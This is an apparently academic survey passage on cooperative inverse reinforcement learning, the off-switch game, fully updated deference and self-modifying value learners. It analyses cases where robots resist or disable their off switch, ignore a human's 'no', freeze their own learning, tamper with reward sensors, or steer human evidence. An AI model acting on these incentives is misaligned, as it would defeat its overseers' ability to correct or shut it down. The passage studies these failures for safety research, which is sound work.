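One round of best responses removes the ceiling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start with the expert who works alone and the literal robot that responds to her. They then imagine a human who anticipates that robot. Finally, they imagine a pragmatic robot that expects such a human. The imagined literal robot is slightly noisy, so it sometimes chooses the worse action.

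Take b = 0.2 and a noise setting of β = 1 for the imagined robot. The team gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one. After seeing a side block, this robot gives the first structure a probability of 1/3, and it places its own block at the side with probability 0.34. After seeing a block on top, it is sure that she wants the second structure, and it wrongly adds another on top with probability only 0.12. The human can therefore expect these scores:

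| She wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| First structure | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Second structure | 1.32 | 1.76 |

If an expert who wanted the second structure ignored the robot's response, she could put her block on top or at the side equally well. Once she considers that response, the top is better because it leaves less room for misunderstanding. A fully rational human would therefore always put her block on top if she wanted the second structure and at the side if she wanted the first. When the pragmatic robot sees a side block, it becomes certain that she wants the first structure, whatever its prior was.

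Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this procedure gives an optimal pair of policies for games they call action-separable. In these games, the best signals for one goal never overlap with those for another, and signalling does not reduce the reward, so the team scores as much as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start. Their algorithm checks both conditions before it returns a solution. The office-supply game meets neither condition, because three actions cannot identify every θ between 0 and 1, and a human with θ = 0.49 loses 0.02 of reward by teaching the robot.

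The result depends heavily on the imagined robot's noise. If the robot never made mistakes, a person who wanted the second structure would score 2 with either position whenever b was below 1/3, and the tie would return. If it makes very few, the two positions score almost the same. At β = 10 and b = 0.2, the block on top is better by about 0.0025 points, which a perfectly rational human would still notice but a real person probably wouldn't.

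The tests reported so far are curves computed for this game, without human participants. With the imagined robot's noise set at β = 1, the literal robot's belief levels off at 2b / (1 + b) as the human becomes more rational, while the pragmatic robot's belief passes one half and approaches 1. These curves confirm the algebra, but they don't show whether people choose their blocks this way.

That question matters because Milli and Dragan found that a pragmatic robot can do badly with a person who isn't teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to people's actions, giving them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the block game, this is true for someone who wants the first structure, because she would put her block at the side anyway. But someone who wants the second structure and isn't trying to teach will put her block at the side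 half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong structure.

Suppose that 20 per cent of people want the first structure and that the robot's prior is also 0.2. The literal robot fails exactly these people, so it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If nobody teaches, the pragmatic robot fails half of the other 80 per cent, so it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If everyone teaches, it is never wrong. The pragmatic robot therefore makes fewer mistakes than the literal robot only if more than half of the people teach.

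### Reward functions that behaviour cannot separate

If every human action has the same probability under two values of θ, observing the human never changes the prior odds between them. Such pairs can exist even if the robot has a perfectly accurate human model and unlimited observations, in which case the choice of prior always matters.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* had already described the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, for rewards that depend only on the state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) allows the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state, and identifies which reward functions a learner cannot tell apart given each of several kinds of data. It assumes unlimited data and a correct human model, so the ambiguity it finds is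 the least a learner can expect.

One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. In the vacuum example, γ is 0.9 and the reward is 1 for every step that begins with a clean floor. If Φ is 10 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, the new reward is 9 for cleaning the floor, −9 for dirtying it and 0 for leaving it as it is.

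Cleaning once and waiting earns 9 under both reward functions, and the tipping policy earns about 4.74 under both, although the functions look quite different. The added terms cancel along any run except for the value of Φ at the start, so they cannot change which action is better or by how much. A Boltzmann-rational person would also make the same mistakes equally often under both functions.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot knows a Boltzmann-rational person's full policy and her β, exactly two sources of ambiguity about her reward function remain. One is potential shaping. The other arises when an action has uncertain results, because her choices depend only on the average reward over those results.

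An optimal person leaves the robot much more uncertain about her reward function, because her policy shows which actions are best but not by how much. If the penalty for dirtying the floor were 900 instead of 9, she would behave the same way, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person would tip the dirt out less often. In the kitchen, a robot that knows β is 2.2 and sees a coffee drinker fill the kettle 29 per cent of the time can work out that the machine is worth 0.4 more to her than the kettle. If it doesn't know β, it can learn only the product of β and that difference.

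Other kinds of data, such as people's judgements about which of two short clips of behaviour is better, can narrow down the reward function further. Skalse and colleagues show that if people choose by the Boltzmann rule and the robot sees enough comparisons of every possible pair, it can recover the reward for everything that can actually happen. Comparisons without mistakes reveal less, because they give only the order of the clips. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to people who do not discount the future at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that most people don't.

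Much of the remaining ambiguity does no harm. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, even in a new environment, as long as the discount factor γ stays the same. The ambiguity from averaging over uncertain results is more dangerous. Suppose a coffee machine randomly makes strong or weak coffee with equal probability. A person who values each at 1 will use it as often as a person who values strong coffee at 2 and weak coffee at 0. The robot can serve both equally well with that machine. If it gets a new machine with a strength setting, it needs to know which person it is serving, but it can't learn this by watching the person use the old machine, however long it watches.

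Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the reward can depend on the next state, and an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment, then a reward function that fits all the old data can assign that action any average reward. They also show that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each source settles something the other leaves open. With the new machine, the robot could let the person set the strength herself, and her choice would separate the two hypotheses that the old machine could not.

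## How the posterior guides action and deference to the human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's choice in a CIRL game doesn't have to depend on everything that has happened so far. Their Theorem 1 turns the two-player game into a POMDP with one decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists what to do for each possible θ. The human can follow the rule because she knows θ, and since the coordinator chose the rule, it can work out from her action which values of θ are still possible.

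In any POMDP, the belief can replace the history, and here only θ is hidden from the coordinator. Every CIRL game therefore has an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the current state and the robot's belief, except that the human's policy also depends on θ (Corollary 1). Suppose one kitchen robot sees the person fill the kettle, while another sees her open the shared cupboard ten times and then fill the kettle. Both give tea a probability of two-thirds, so if the kitchens are in the same state, the same action is best for both. A successor that kept the belief could therefore delete its records of past mornings and lose nothing. But the corollary is about optimal pairs, so it assumes that the robot computed its belief using the policy the human actually follows.

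### Acting on the mean reward

Theorem 2 of the same paper covers the deployment phase of an apprenticeship game, when the robot will get no more evidence about θ. Its belief b no longer changes, so the reward it expects from action a in state s is always the same weighted average:

R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ).

The robot should act as if R̄, the average reward function under its belief, were the human's known reward function. Two beliefs with the same average therefore lead to the same behaviour, however different they are otherwise.

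The robot in the office-supply game followed this rule when it acted on a mean of 0.25. Suppose the human instead makes two staples only if θ is below 1/3. When a robot with a uniform prior sees her make two staples, its belief becomes uniform on [0, 1/3), with a mean of 1/6. It then makes 90 staples, just as it would if it were certain that θ was 1/6.

The robot can use the mean of θ here because the reward is linear in θ. In games where it isn't, the robot has to average the rewards themselves. If the robot knows that a person wants her room at either 18 or 24 degrees, but not which, and no other temperature is any use to her, the mean of θ might be 21, which is certainly wrong.

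### What further evidence is worth

The spread of the belief matters again if the robot can still learn something. Suppose one robot in the office-supply game is certain that θ is 0.5, and another thinks that θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If they have to act now, both make 50 of each item and expect a reward of 50. If the human can first show them which item she prefers, the first robot still expects 50, but the second will make 90 of that item and get a reward of 90. The evidence raises only the second robot's expected reward, by 40, although both beliefs have the same mean.

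Evidence about θ does not always help a robot that is uncertain about it. If the robot's belief is uniform on [0, 1/3), learning the exact value of θ would not improve its choice, because making 90 staples is best for every θ below 4/9.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, an agent never expects to do worse by learning something before it chooses. Neth (2025) sets out the conditions in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The evidence must be free and must leave the agent's options unchanged, and the agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to see the evidence, because evidence can mislead. Neth also thinks an advanced AI system would have some doubt about its own updating, since it is a physical system that can go wrong. Any such doubt makes it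 rational to refuse free evidence in some situations.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the value of evidence to explain why a robot might let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, so a rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0.

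Neth works through an example from Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's belief about the hotel's value to her is uniform between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice will approve, and the hotels she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more than booking at once because, 40 per cent of the time, Alice prevents a booking that would be worth −20 on average.

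Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, even if it is very confident that the action is good. The proof requires the human's decision to depend on U. If Alice switched Rob off half the time at random, asking would be worth only 5, half the value of booking at once. Similarly, the robot has no incentive to leave itself exposed to lightning, because whether lightning switches it off doesn't depend on U.

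The incentive to wait gets weaker as the belief narrows. In this table Rob always expects the hotel to be worth 10, but becomes more certain of it:

| Rob's belief about U | Book at once | Ask Alice | Gain from asking | Error rate that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −20 to 40 | 10 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 20% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 10% |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

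The gain is zero once Rob has ruled out every negative value. For normally distributed beliefs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the gain approaches zero as the standard deviation does. If the human is rational, a robot that is certain of U has no reason either to disable its off switch or to protect it.

A designer might make the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the effect of this when the robot sees a noisy signal of a customer's preference. The robot was most useful when the spread of its belief matched that of the correct posterior. A wider belief made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from. So a successor with a wider belief than its predecessor may be less useful, even if it is safer.

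### People who make mistakes

The last column of the table shows how often Alice can give the wrong answer before Rob stops asking, a limit that falls as Rob becomes more confident. If she errs with probability ε whatever she prefers, then in the first row asking is worth 18(1 − ε) − 8ε, or 18 − 26ε. This falls below 10 once ε passes 8/26, or about 31 per cent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is quite sure what it should do, the toddler is a poor judge, and nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch. For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the gain from waiting is

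Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is the slope of that function. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. The first term is the benefit of her allowing good actions more often than bad ones, which is larger when the robot is more uncertain. If she presses the switch at random, the slope is zero and the robot never gains by waiting for her.

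*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) also describes deference as a balance between the robot's confidence in its own decision and its confidence in the human's. The human knows what she wants, but in millisecond stock trading, for example, she can't process the data fast enough to decide well.

Neth shows that even a small error rate in Alice's answers can make asking her worse than acting at once. Suppose Rob's belief about the value of booking is uniform between −10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40 in expectation, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. The errors could come from a noisy microphone, but Alice might also be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants, which is harder to fix.

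This is consistent with Good's theorem, because a robot that defers doesn't just learn what the human decides but has to do it, so it gives up some of its options. At an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring is worth about 39.7, while listening to Alice and then choosing freely is worth 40. Rob is willing to listen only because it can ignore her answer, and it will book the hotel even after a "no", since it still expects the hotel to be worth about 2.8.

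If Rob's prior is reasonable, ignoring Alice is also better for her on average. Neth objects that this depends entirely on the prior. The off-switch game was appealing because the robot would defer even if its designers couldn't write down the right reward function. But if people can err, the designers need to write down the right prior over reward functions instead, which Neth presumes is just as hard.

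### Private information

In the 2016 CIRL game, both players see the whole state, so the robot never knows anything the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot may avoid the off switch even if the human is perfectly rational.

In their main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has written is legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

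| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. She should refuse if she has version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agree if she has version 2.0, where the average is 2. The overall average is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, because the person can then infer from the wait that the code is modern and use that in her decision. Legacy code then has an average payoff of 1, and modern code has a payoff of 5 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the overall average is 1.75.

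Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer in optimal play if it has no useful information beyond what the human has. It never needs to defer if she has none beyond what it has. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a second version of the example there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

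| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant should always wait, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A at once and wait only with code B. She can now refuse B on version 1.0 and accept it on 1.1, and the average payoff rises to 4/3, although the assistant asks her only half the time.

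If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again. But Garber and colleagues also construct games in which a larger but still limited set of messages reduces deference. The human always gets the highest possible payoff in these games, but Garber and colleagues argue that they still matter because the payoff function may not capture everything she wants. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

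### More rounds and costly questions

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) test three other assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that asking her carries no penalty. They call a robot corrigible when it gives the human the chance to switch it off and obeys if she does.

The first example extends the game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the first action is worse than shutting down, but it still knows nothing about the second, and there are 99 rounds left. Suppose it thinks the second action is equally likely to gain or lose 1 per round. It can ignore the instruction, do nothing for the rest of the first round, and propose the second action in the next. If the human approves, it can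 repeat that action until the end. This plan is worth 49.5 on average, while shutting down is worth 0.

Freedman and Gleave fix the game by letting the human say "wait" as well. She should say this if she dislikes the robot's proposed action but another action would be better than shutting down. If she tells the robot to shut down instead, it can infer that none of its other actions is better than shutting down. This fix requires her to know what the robot's other actions would be worth.

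Longer games make mistakes more likely too, because Alice may have to judge a plan with many steps and branches. She could reject any plan that doesn't make Rob ask before each small step, but then the number of questions grows with the length of the game. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that checks before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. If a question takes some of Alice's time, Rob should ask only when the gain from asking is larger than the value of that time. In the table above, Rob should ask in the first row if her time is worth less than 8, but in the third only if it is worth less than 1.25.

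A commenter on the post also doubted that small steps are always easy to judge. Someone asked to approve each bit that an AI system sends over the internet wouldn't know what the whole message would do.

Freedman and Gleave point out that their disobedient robots usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected. They hope deference might therefore fail gracefully. Neth's example is less encouraging, because Rob books the hotel after Alice has said no.

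### Fully updated deference

The human's decision is the robot's only source of evidence in the original off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

Suppose Rob could find out exactly what the expensive hotel is worth to Alice by reading her old messages, and there is also a guest house worth 5 to her. If Rob believes the hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to her, asking Alice is still worth 18, because if she says no, she switches Rob off and gets neither. If Rob disables its off switch, reads the messages, and books the hotel if she would like it and the guest house if she wouldn't, it expects 18 + 0.4 × 5 = 20. Rob's uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from Alice, but not necessarily to let her switch it off.

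*Problem of fully updated deference*, a page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, makes this objection in general form. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates it with a robot that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and when its programmer lunges for the off switch, it rules them out. If it had to guess between the other two, it would be right half the time, so it should let itself be switched off if it expects people on their own to achieve more than half of what it could achieve if it knew the answer. But it would do better still to stay on, find out the answer and act on it.

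*Problem of fully updated deference* argues that designing a robot so that it can't find out what people want would also remove its reason to defer to them. The robot defers because it believes that people's actions depend on what they really want, so it can also learn what they want by watching them. If their actions revealed nothing, it would have no reason to expect them to do better than it could. Once it has learned all it can, it averages over any remaining uncertainty, as in Theorem 2, and acts like a robot with a fixed reward function. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off even while it is still uncertain.

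This need not be bad for the human. If a fully updated robot has learned her true reward function, it should carry on by her own standards. *Problem of fully updated deference* accepts that designers who could guarantee this result would have solved most of the problem. The danger is that the robot may settle on the wrong reward function. In Alexander's deliberately absurd version, the robot cares about people's favourite colour but is sure they want paperclips. It asks which colour they like, kills them and fills the universe with red paperclips.

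In reply to the essay, Russell said that teaching a machine to learn human values is real progress, even if the designers still have to get the learning method right. He offered the analogy that writing an algorithm for square roots is much easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI agreed that a rule for learning values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he objected that a robot whose rule leads to the wrong values will pursue them and resist being switched off, just as it would if someone had programmed those values in directly.

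Russell also maintained that, for the reasons in the original paper, the robot would let itself be switched off because it starts with a weak prior and converges only gradually. This is a good answer for a robot that can learn only from the human's decision, but it doesn't cover the case where Rob can read Alice's messages and has a guest house to book afterwards. In that case, Rob prefers to disable the switch while it is still very uncertain about what Alice wants.

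The same commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post argued that misspecification is a bigger problem than irrationality. A robot can still learn from someone who makes mistakes if it has an accurate model of her mistakes and its prior includes her true values. Someone who reliably confused "yes" and "no" would be as informative as someone who never did. But if the robot's model of her mistakes is wrong, it will misread her corrections too. In an example Gleave gave, a robot is convinced that a person loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it concludes that she is reluctant to admit her plain tastes, so it brings her vanilla.

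## Why a self-modifying agent keeps or discards its uncertainty

Omohundro argued that a system with a fixed goal will protect that goal, because a successor with a different goal would do badly by the standard of the current one. Everitt and colleagues formalized this argument and found that it holds only for agents that judge their own future in a particular way. Their results also help explain when a robot that is still learning what a person values will protect its uncertainty and when it will discard it.

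### Three ways to judge the future

In their model, every action has one part that affects the world and another that picks the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent stays unchanged if it picks the one it already has. It can make any change at any time. A real system could not do this, but a guarantee for such an agent also covers less capable ones.

To compare actions, the agent has to predict what it will do later and then score the results. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that do this differently:

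- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts that its present policy will choose all its later actions, even if it is about to replace that policy.
- A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts that its successor's policy will choose the later actions.

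The vacuum robot shows the difference, with the clean-floor reward as its utility function and γ still at 0.9. Suppose the robot vacuums the dirty room in the first step and, in the same step, resets its utility function to a constant 1. Its successor has no reason to prefer a clean floor. Let us say that it tips the dirt out at the next step and then does nothing. Simple arithmetic gives these scores:

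| Agent | Vacuum, then wait | Vacuum and reset the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 |
| Realistic | 9 | 0.9 |

The hedonistic robot prefers to reset itself because its new utility function will assign every step a utility of 1. The ignorant robot has no preference because it expects to keep waiting beside a clean floor however it changes its program. Only the realistic robot predicts that, if it resets itself, the floor will be clean at the start of just one step.

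Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. In Theorem 14, they prove that no policy scores higher for the hedonistic agent than always resetting the utility function to a constant 1, which earns the maximum possible total, 1/(1 − γ). The chess agent that reset its own utility function followed this policy. In the worst case, such an agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its score, and people might find it hard to stop.

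Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent's score stays the same if we change only the self-modifying part of an action. The agent might damage itself, because doing so would not lower its score. Designers who treat an agent as separate from its world will typically build an agent of this kind.

Under Theorem 16, a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only harmless changes to itself. Every action that it or its successors take is as good, by the original utility function, as the one the original policy would have chosen.

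### What the guarantee for realistic agents assumes

The proof of Theorem 16 works one step at a time. Suppose an agent that has acted optimally so far is considering a successor that would make a bad choice after some observation. Keeping its original policy would do at least as well after every other observation and better after that one. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so the successor has a strictly lower expected score, and an optimal agent won't pick it. The same argument then applies to the successor's own choice of successor.

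The agent must know what each modification would do to it. Its predictions and utility function must also be "modification-independent", meaning they depend on what the agent does in the world but not on how it changes itself. The second condition fails if a modification uses electricity that somebody has to pay for, or if a person reads the agent's new code and starts to treat the agent differently.

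The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor might act terribly in a situation that never comes up. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly true by definition, because these agents maximise the same quantity that the researchers use to measure performance. The more informative part of the theorem is that it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

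Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent will never replace its policy if its discount factor is constant, its environment cannot read or alter its program, and it switches only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that, because of the last condition, he showed only that at least one optimal policy is non-modifying, which is also true for ignorant agents.

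### The naive value learner

A realistic agent protects the function it uses to score the future. Everitt and colleagues warn that this is a problem if the function is supposed to change as the agent learns, because the agent will then have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) warns that a system may remove its own ability to learn values. He imagines a system that gives a high rating to a world full of cheap animatronic figures that look like happy people. The system predicts that more training data would lower this rating and lead it to build fewer figures. If it can delete the part of its program that learns from the data, it may well do so, because deletion leads to a better outcome by its current ratings. Its programmers could try to lock that code, but Soares thinks they could not rely on the lock once the system could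 model itself and consider changing itself. He wants the system to give deletion a low rating even when it is possible, but he knew of no complete proposal for achieving this.

An agent with this flaw, called a naive value learner, treats its current best estimate of the reward function as its goal and judges its future learning by that estimate. A numerical example can be calculated from the office-supply game, though neither paper gives one.

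The robot starts with a uniform prior, so its best estimate of θ is 0.5. The human is about to make two staples or two paperclips, as an expert working alone would. Before she does, the robot can freeze its estimate or leave itself able to learn. If it freezes the estimate, it will make 50 of each item. If it learns, it will make 90 of whichever item she demonstrates. Under its present estimate, the first batch is worth 50 and the second 45, so the naive learner freezes the estimate. A person with θ = 0.1 then gets a batch worth 50 to her instead of one worth 81.

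Soares's system could predict that new data would lower its rating. The office robot can't predict which way its estimate will move, because it is equally likely to fall to 0.25 or rise to 0.75, which average to its present 0.5. It still freezes its estimate, because either change would lead to a batch that is worse by its present estimate.

This happens whatever the numbers are. Let R̂ be the robot's present estimate of the reward function, and let a(e) be the action it would take after seeing evidence e. No action can beat the one that is best under R̂, so

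Σ P(e) R̂(a(e)) ≤ max R̂(a),

where the sum runs over the possible evidence and the maximum is over the robot's actions. By the robot's own scoring, learning can never help. It does no harm only if the evidence never leads to an action that R̂ ranks below the best one. A naive value learner therefore tolerates learning only when the learning makes no difference by its present standard.

A robot can have this flaw even if it keeps a full and correct posterior. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that updates a probability distribution over utility functions at every step and always maximises the average utility under its current distribution. This is right when no more evidence is coming. But the average changes with each update, so the agent in effect has a new goal at every step. It will try to avoid learning so that its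 future selves pursue similar goals, and in the extreme case it will remove its ability to learn. In the office-supply game, the average reward function under a uniform belief equals the reward function at θ = 0.5, so this agent would freeze for the same reason as the naive learner that keeps only a single estimate.

### An agent that prefers to keep learning

Daniel Dewey proposed a different kind of value learner in *Learning What to Value* (2011). *Value learning*, a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes his description of an agent with a "pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each one, given everything that has happened so far. The agent scores each possible future using the probabilities it would assign after seeing that future's evidence.

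In the notation used for CIRL, with b(θ) as the robot's present belief, the two kinds of learner give a plan these scores:

- Naive learner: Σ P(e) b(θ) R(a(e); θ)
- Dewey's learner: Σ P(e) P(θ | e) R(a(e); θ)

Both sums run over every combination of e and θ, and only the middle factor differs. The naive learner multiplies P(e) by b(θ), which would be correct if the evidence were independent of θ. Dewey's learner multiplies P(e) by P(θ | e), which gives the joint probability of θ and the evidence. Its score is therefore the expected reward over everything the robot is unsure about.

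In the office-supply game, the batch that the robot makes after the demonstration is worth 67.5 on average, whichever item the human chose. The batches are the ones the naive learner considered, but the scores are very different:

| How the robot scores the future | Keep learning | Freeze |
|---|---|---|
| By its present estimate, θ = 0.5 | 45 | 50 |
| By the joint distribution of θ and the evidence | 67.5 | 50 |

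The second robot's objective is always to maximise expected reward under the joint distribution. Evidence changes its belief about θ but not its objective, so a successor that has learned more still has the same one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this separation between objective and information into CIRL, and the coordinator in their proof maximises the same kind of expected reward.

Good's theorem on free evidence gives the general reason for this robot to keep learning. After any piece of evidence, the action that is best given that evidence is at least as good as the action a frozen robot would take. Averaging over all the evidence gives

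Σ P(e) max E[R(a; θ) | e] ≥ max E[R(a; θ)],

where both maxima are over the robot's actions. The inequality is strict if some evidence would make the frozen robot's action worse than another. It points the opposite way from the naive learner's inequality, although both robots may have the same prior and the same human model.

Good's result also requires that the agent's actions not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, as London and Mohseni (2025) mention in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. The guarantee can fail in games, where one player's action often affects what another player does. In a CIRL game, θ is fixed, so the robot can't change what it is trying to learn. It can still change the human's behaviour, so the comparison above holds only if the robot's choice to freeze or learn doesn't affect what she demonstrates.

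London and Mohseni also extend the theorem from learning facts to refining one's own values. They argue that, under quite general conditions, an agent gains on average by pausing to refine its values before it acts. In their model, an agent can't expect refinement to move its judgements in any particular direction. The same holds for a robot with a joint distribution, because its average later belief always equals its present one. If it expected the evidence to make staples look less valuable, it would already think them less valuable.

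Dewey's learner scores the future with its later beliefs, but it differs from a hedonistic agent when it considers rewriting its belief to become certain that θ is 0. After the rewrite, the robot would make 90 staples and value them at 90. A hedonistic robot would therefore score the plan at 90. Dewey's learner would score it at 45, because it uses the probability of θ given the evidence, which the rewrite doesn't affect.

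We can now apply Theorem 16 to a CIRL robot, although Everitt and colleagues do not do so. Treat the human's policy as fixed, so that she is part of the robot's environment. After a history h, let the utility of the latest step be its expected reward,

u(h) = Σ P(θ | h) R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The function u never changes, and learning only makes h longer. Suppose that every observation has some probability, that the human responds only to what the robot does in the world, and that the robot knows what each modification would do. The theorem then implies that a realistic robot with an optimal policy will choose only successors that act as well as one that kept the posterior and went on updating it. This is a guarantee about behaviour, so it doesn't require the successor to store its belief in the same form.

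The robot must also be realistic, meaning that it predicts how modifying itself would change its later behavior. An ignorant robot with the same objective would expect 67.5 whether or not it froze its belief, because it would assume that it would keep its present policy and learn from the demonstration. It could therefore delete its uncertainty by accident and end up with 50.

### Steering the evidence

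A learner that evaluates future outcomes using the beliefs it will hold later may have a reason to influence the evidence that shapes those beliefs. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent that learns its goal from a reward signal. The agent assigns a probability of two-thirds to the hypothesis that it should win and one-third to the hypothesis that it should lose. A loss is worth −1 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, while a neutral position is worth 0 under both.

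The agent can lose on purpose and modify its reward sensor so that it always reads 1. Its learning rule treats the reading as accurate, so the agent becomes certain that it was meant to lose. The plan is worth 1 according to that later belief but −1/3 according to the agent's present belief, so the agent should stay in the neutral position.

The error comes from two sets of predictions that disagree. The agent's model of the world predicts a reading of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about its goal imply a probability of one-third for that reading after a loss. Everitt and Hutter forbid any action for which the two predictions differ. They prove that, under this restriction, the agent's average later belief equals its present belief, and it has no incentive to tamper with the sensor. Their proof covers an agent that acts only once, and they leave longer interactions for later work.

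The rule is a version of a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which examines how an agent's existing values affect its willingness to learn new ones and its incentive to manipulate the learning process. Armstrong claims a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but notes that assuming agents work this way may be too restrictive.

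A CIRL robot could make a similar mistake if its model of the human left out the robot's own influence. Suppose the kitchen robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to the person preferring tea, then hides the coffee. The person fills the kettle, which she would now do whichever drink she preferred. A model that ignores the hiding still treats filling the kettle as three times as likely if she prefers tea, so the robot raises its probability to two-thirds. An accurate model gives a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 0.4. If the robot makes better tea than coffee, only the inaccurate model gives it a reason to hide the coffee.

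Everitt and Hutter think that, for their own agent, a single model of both the true reward and every way of corrupting the signal would probably solve the problem directly. But they fear such a model would usually be too hard to specify. A human model that covered every way a robot might influence a person seems at least as hard to specify.

### Short-sighted planning

Dewey's learner considers the entire future, which no practical system can do. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, points out that simple approximations can bring back the incentive to stop learning. An agent that looks only N steps ahead will want its next version to look N − 1 steps ahead, and the version after that N − 2. If the next version looked N steps ahead, it would count a step that the present agent ignores, which the present agent would see as an unwanted change of values.

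Such an agent can cause trouble even without access to its own code. The post describes a Go program that looks a moderate number of moves ahead and evaluates the resulting board with an approximate formula. It might play a weaker move to limit its later options, because it expects its future self to evaluate the board in a way that is wrong by its current standard.

Adding a second demonstration to the office-supply game shows the effect on learning. The first demonstration is still the expert's choice, and the second reveals θ exactly. Suppose the robot scores all its plans with the belief it will have after the first demonstration. If the human makes two staples, that belief will be uniform between 0 and 0.5.

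A robot that stops learning at this point makes 90 staples, which are worth 67.5 on average. A robot that continues learning will switch to 50 of each if θ turns out to be above 4/9, which happens one time in nine. The short-sighted robot judges each switch by its belief after the first demonstration, so it counts the switch as replacing a batch worth 67.5 with one worth 50, and it values continued learning at about 65.6. The correct value is about 67.8, because the robot switches only when the person would prefer 50 of each. The short-sighted robot therefore chooses to learn from the first demonstration and ignore the second.

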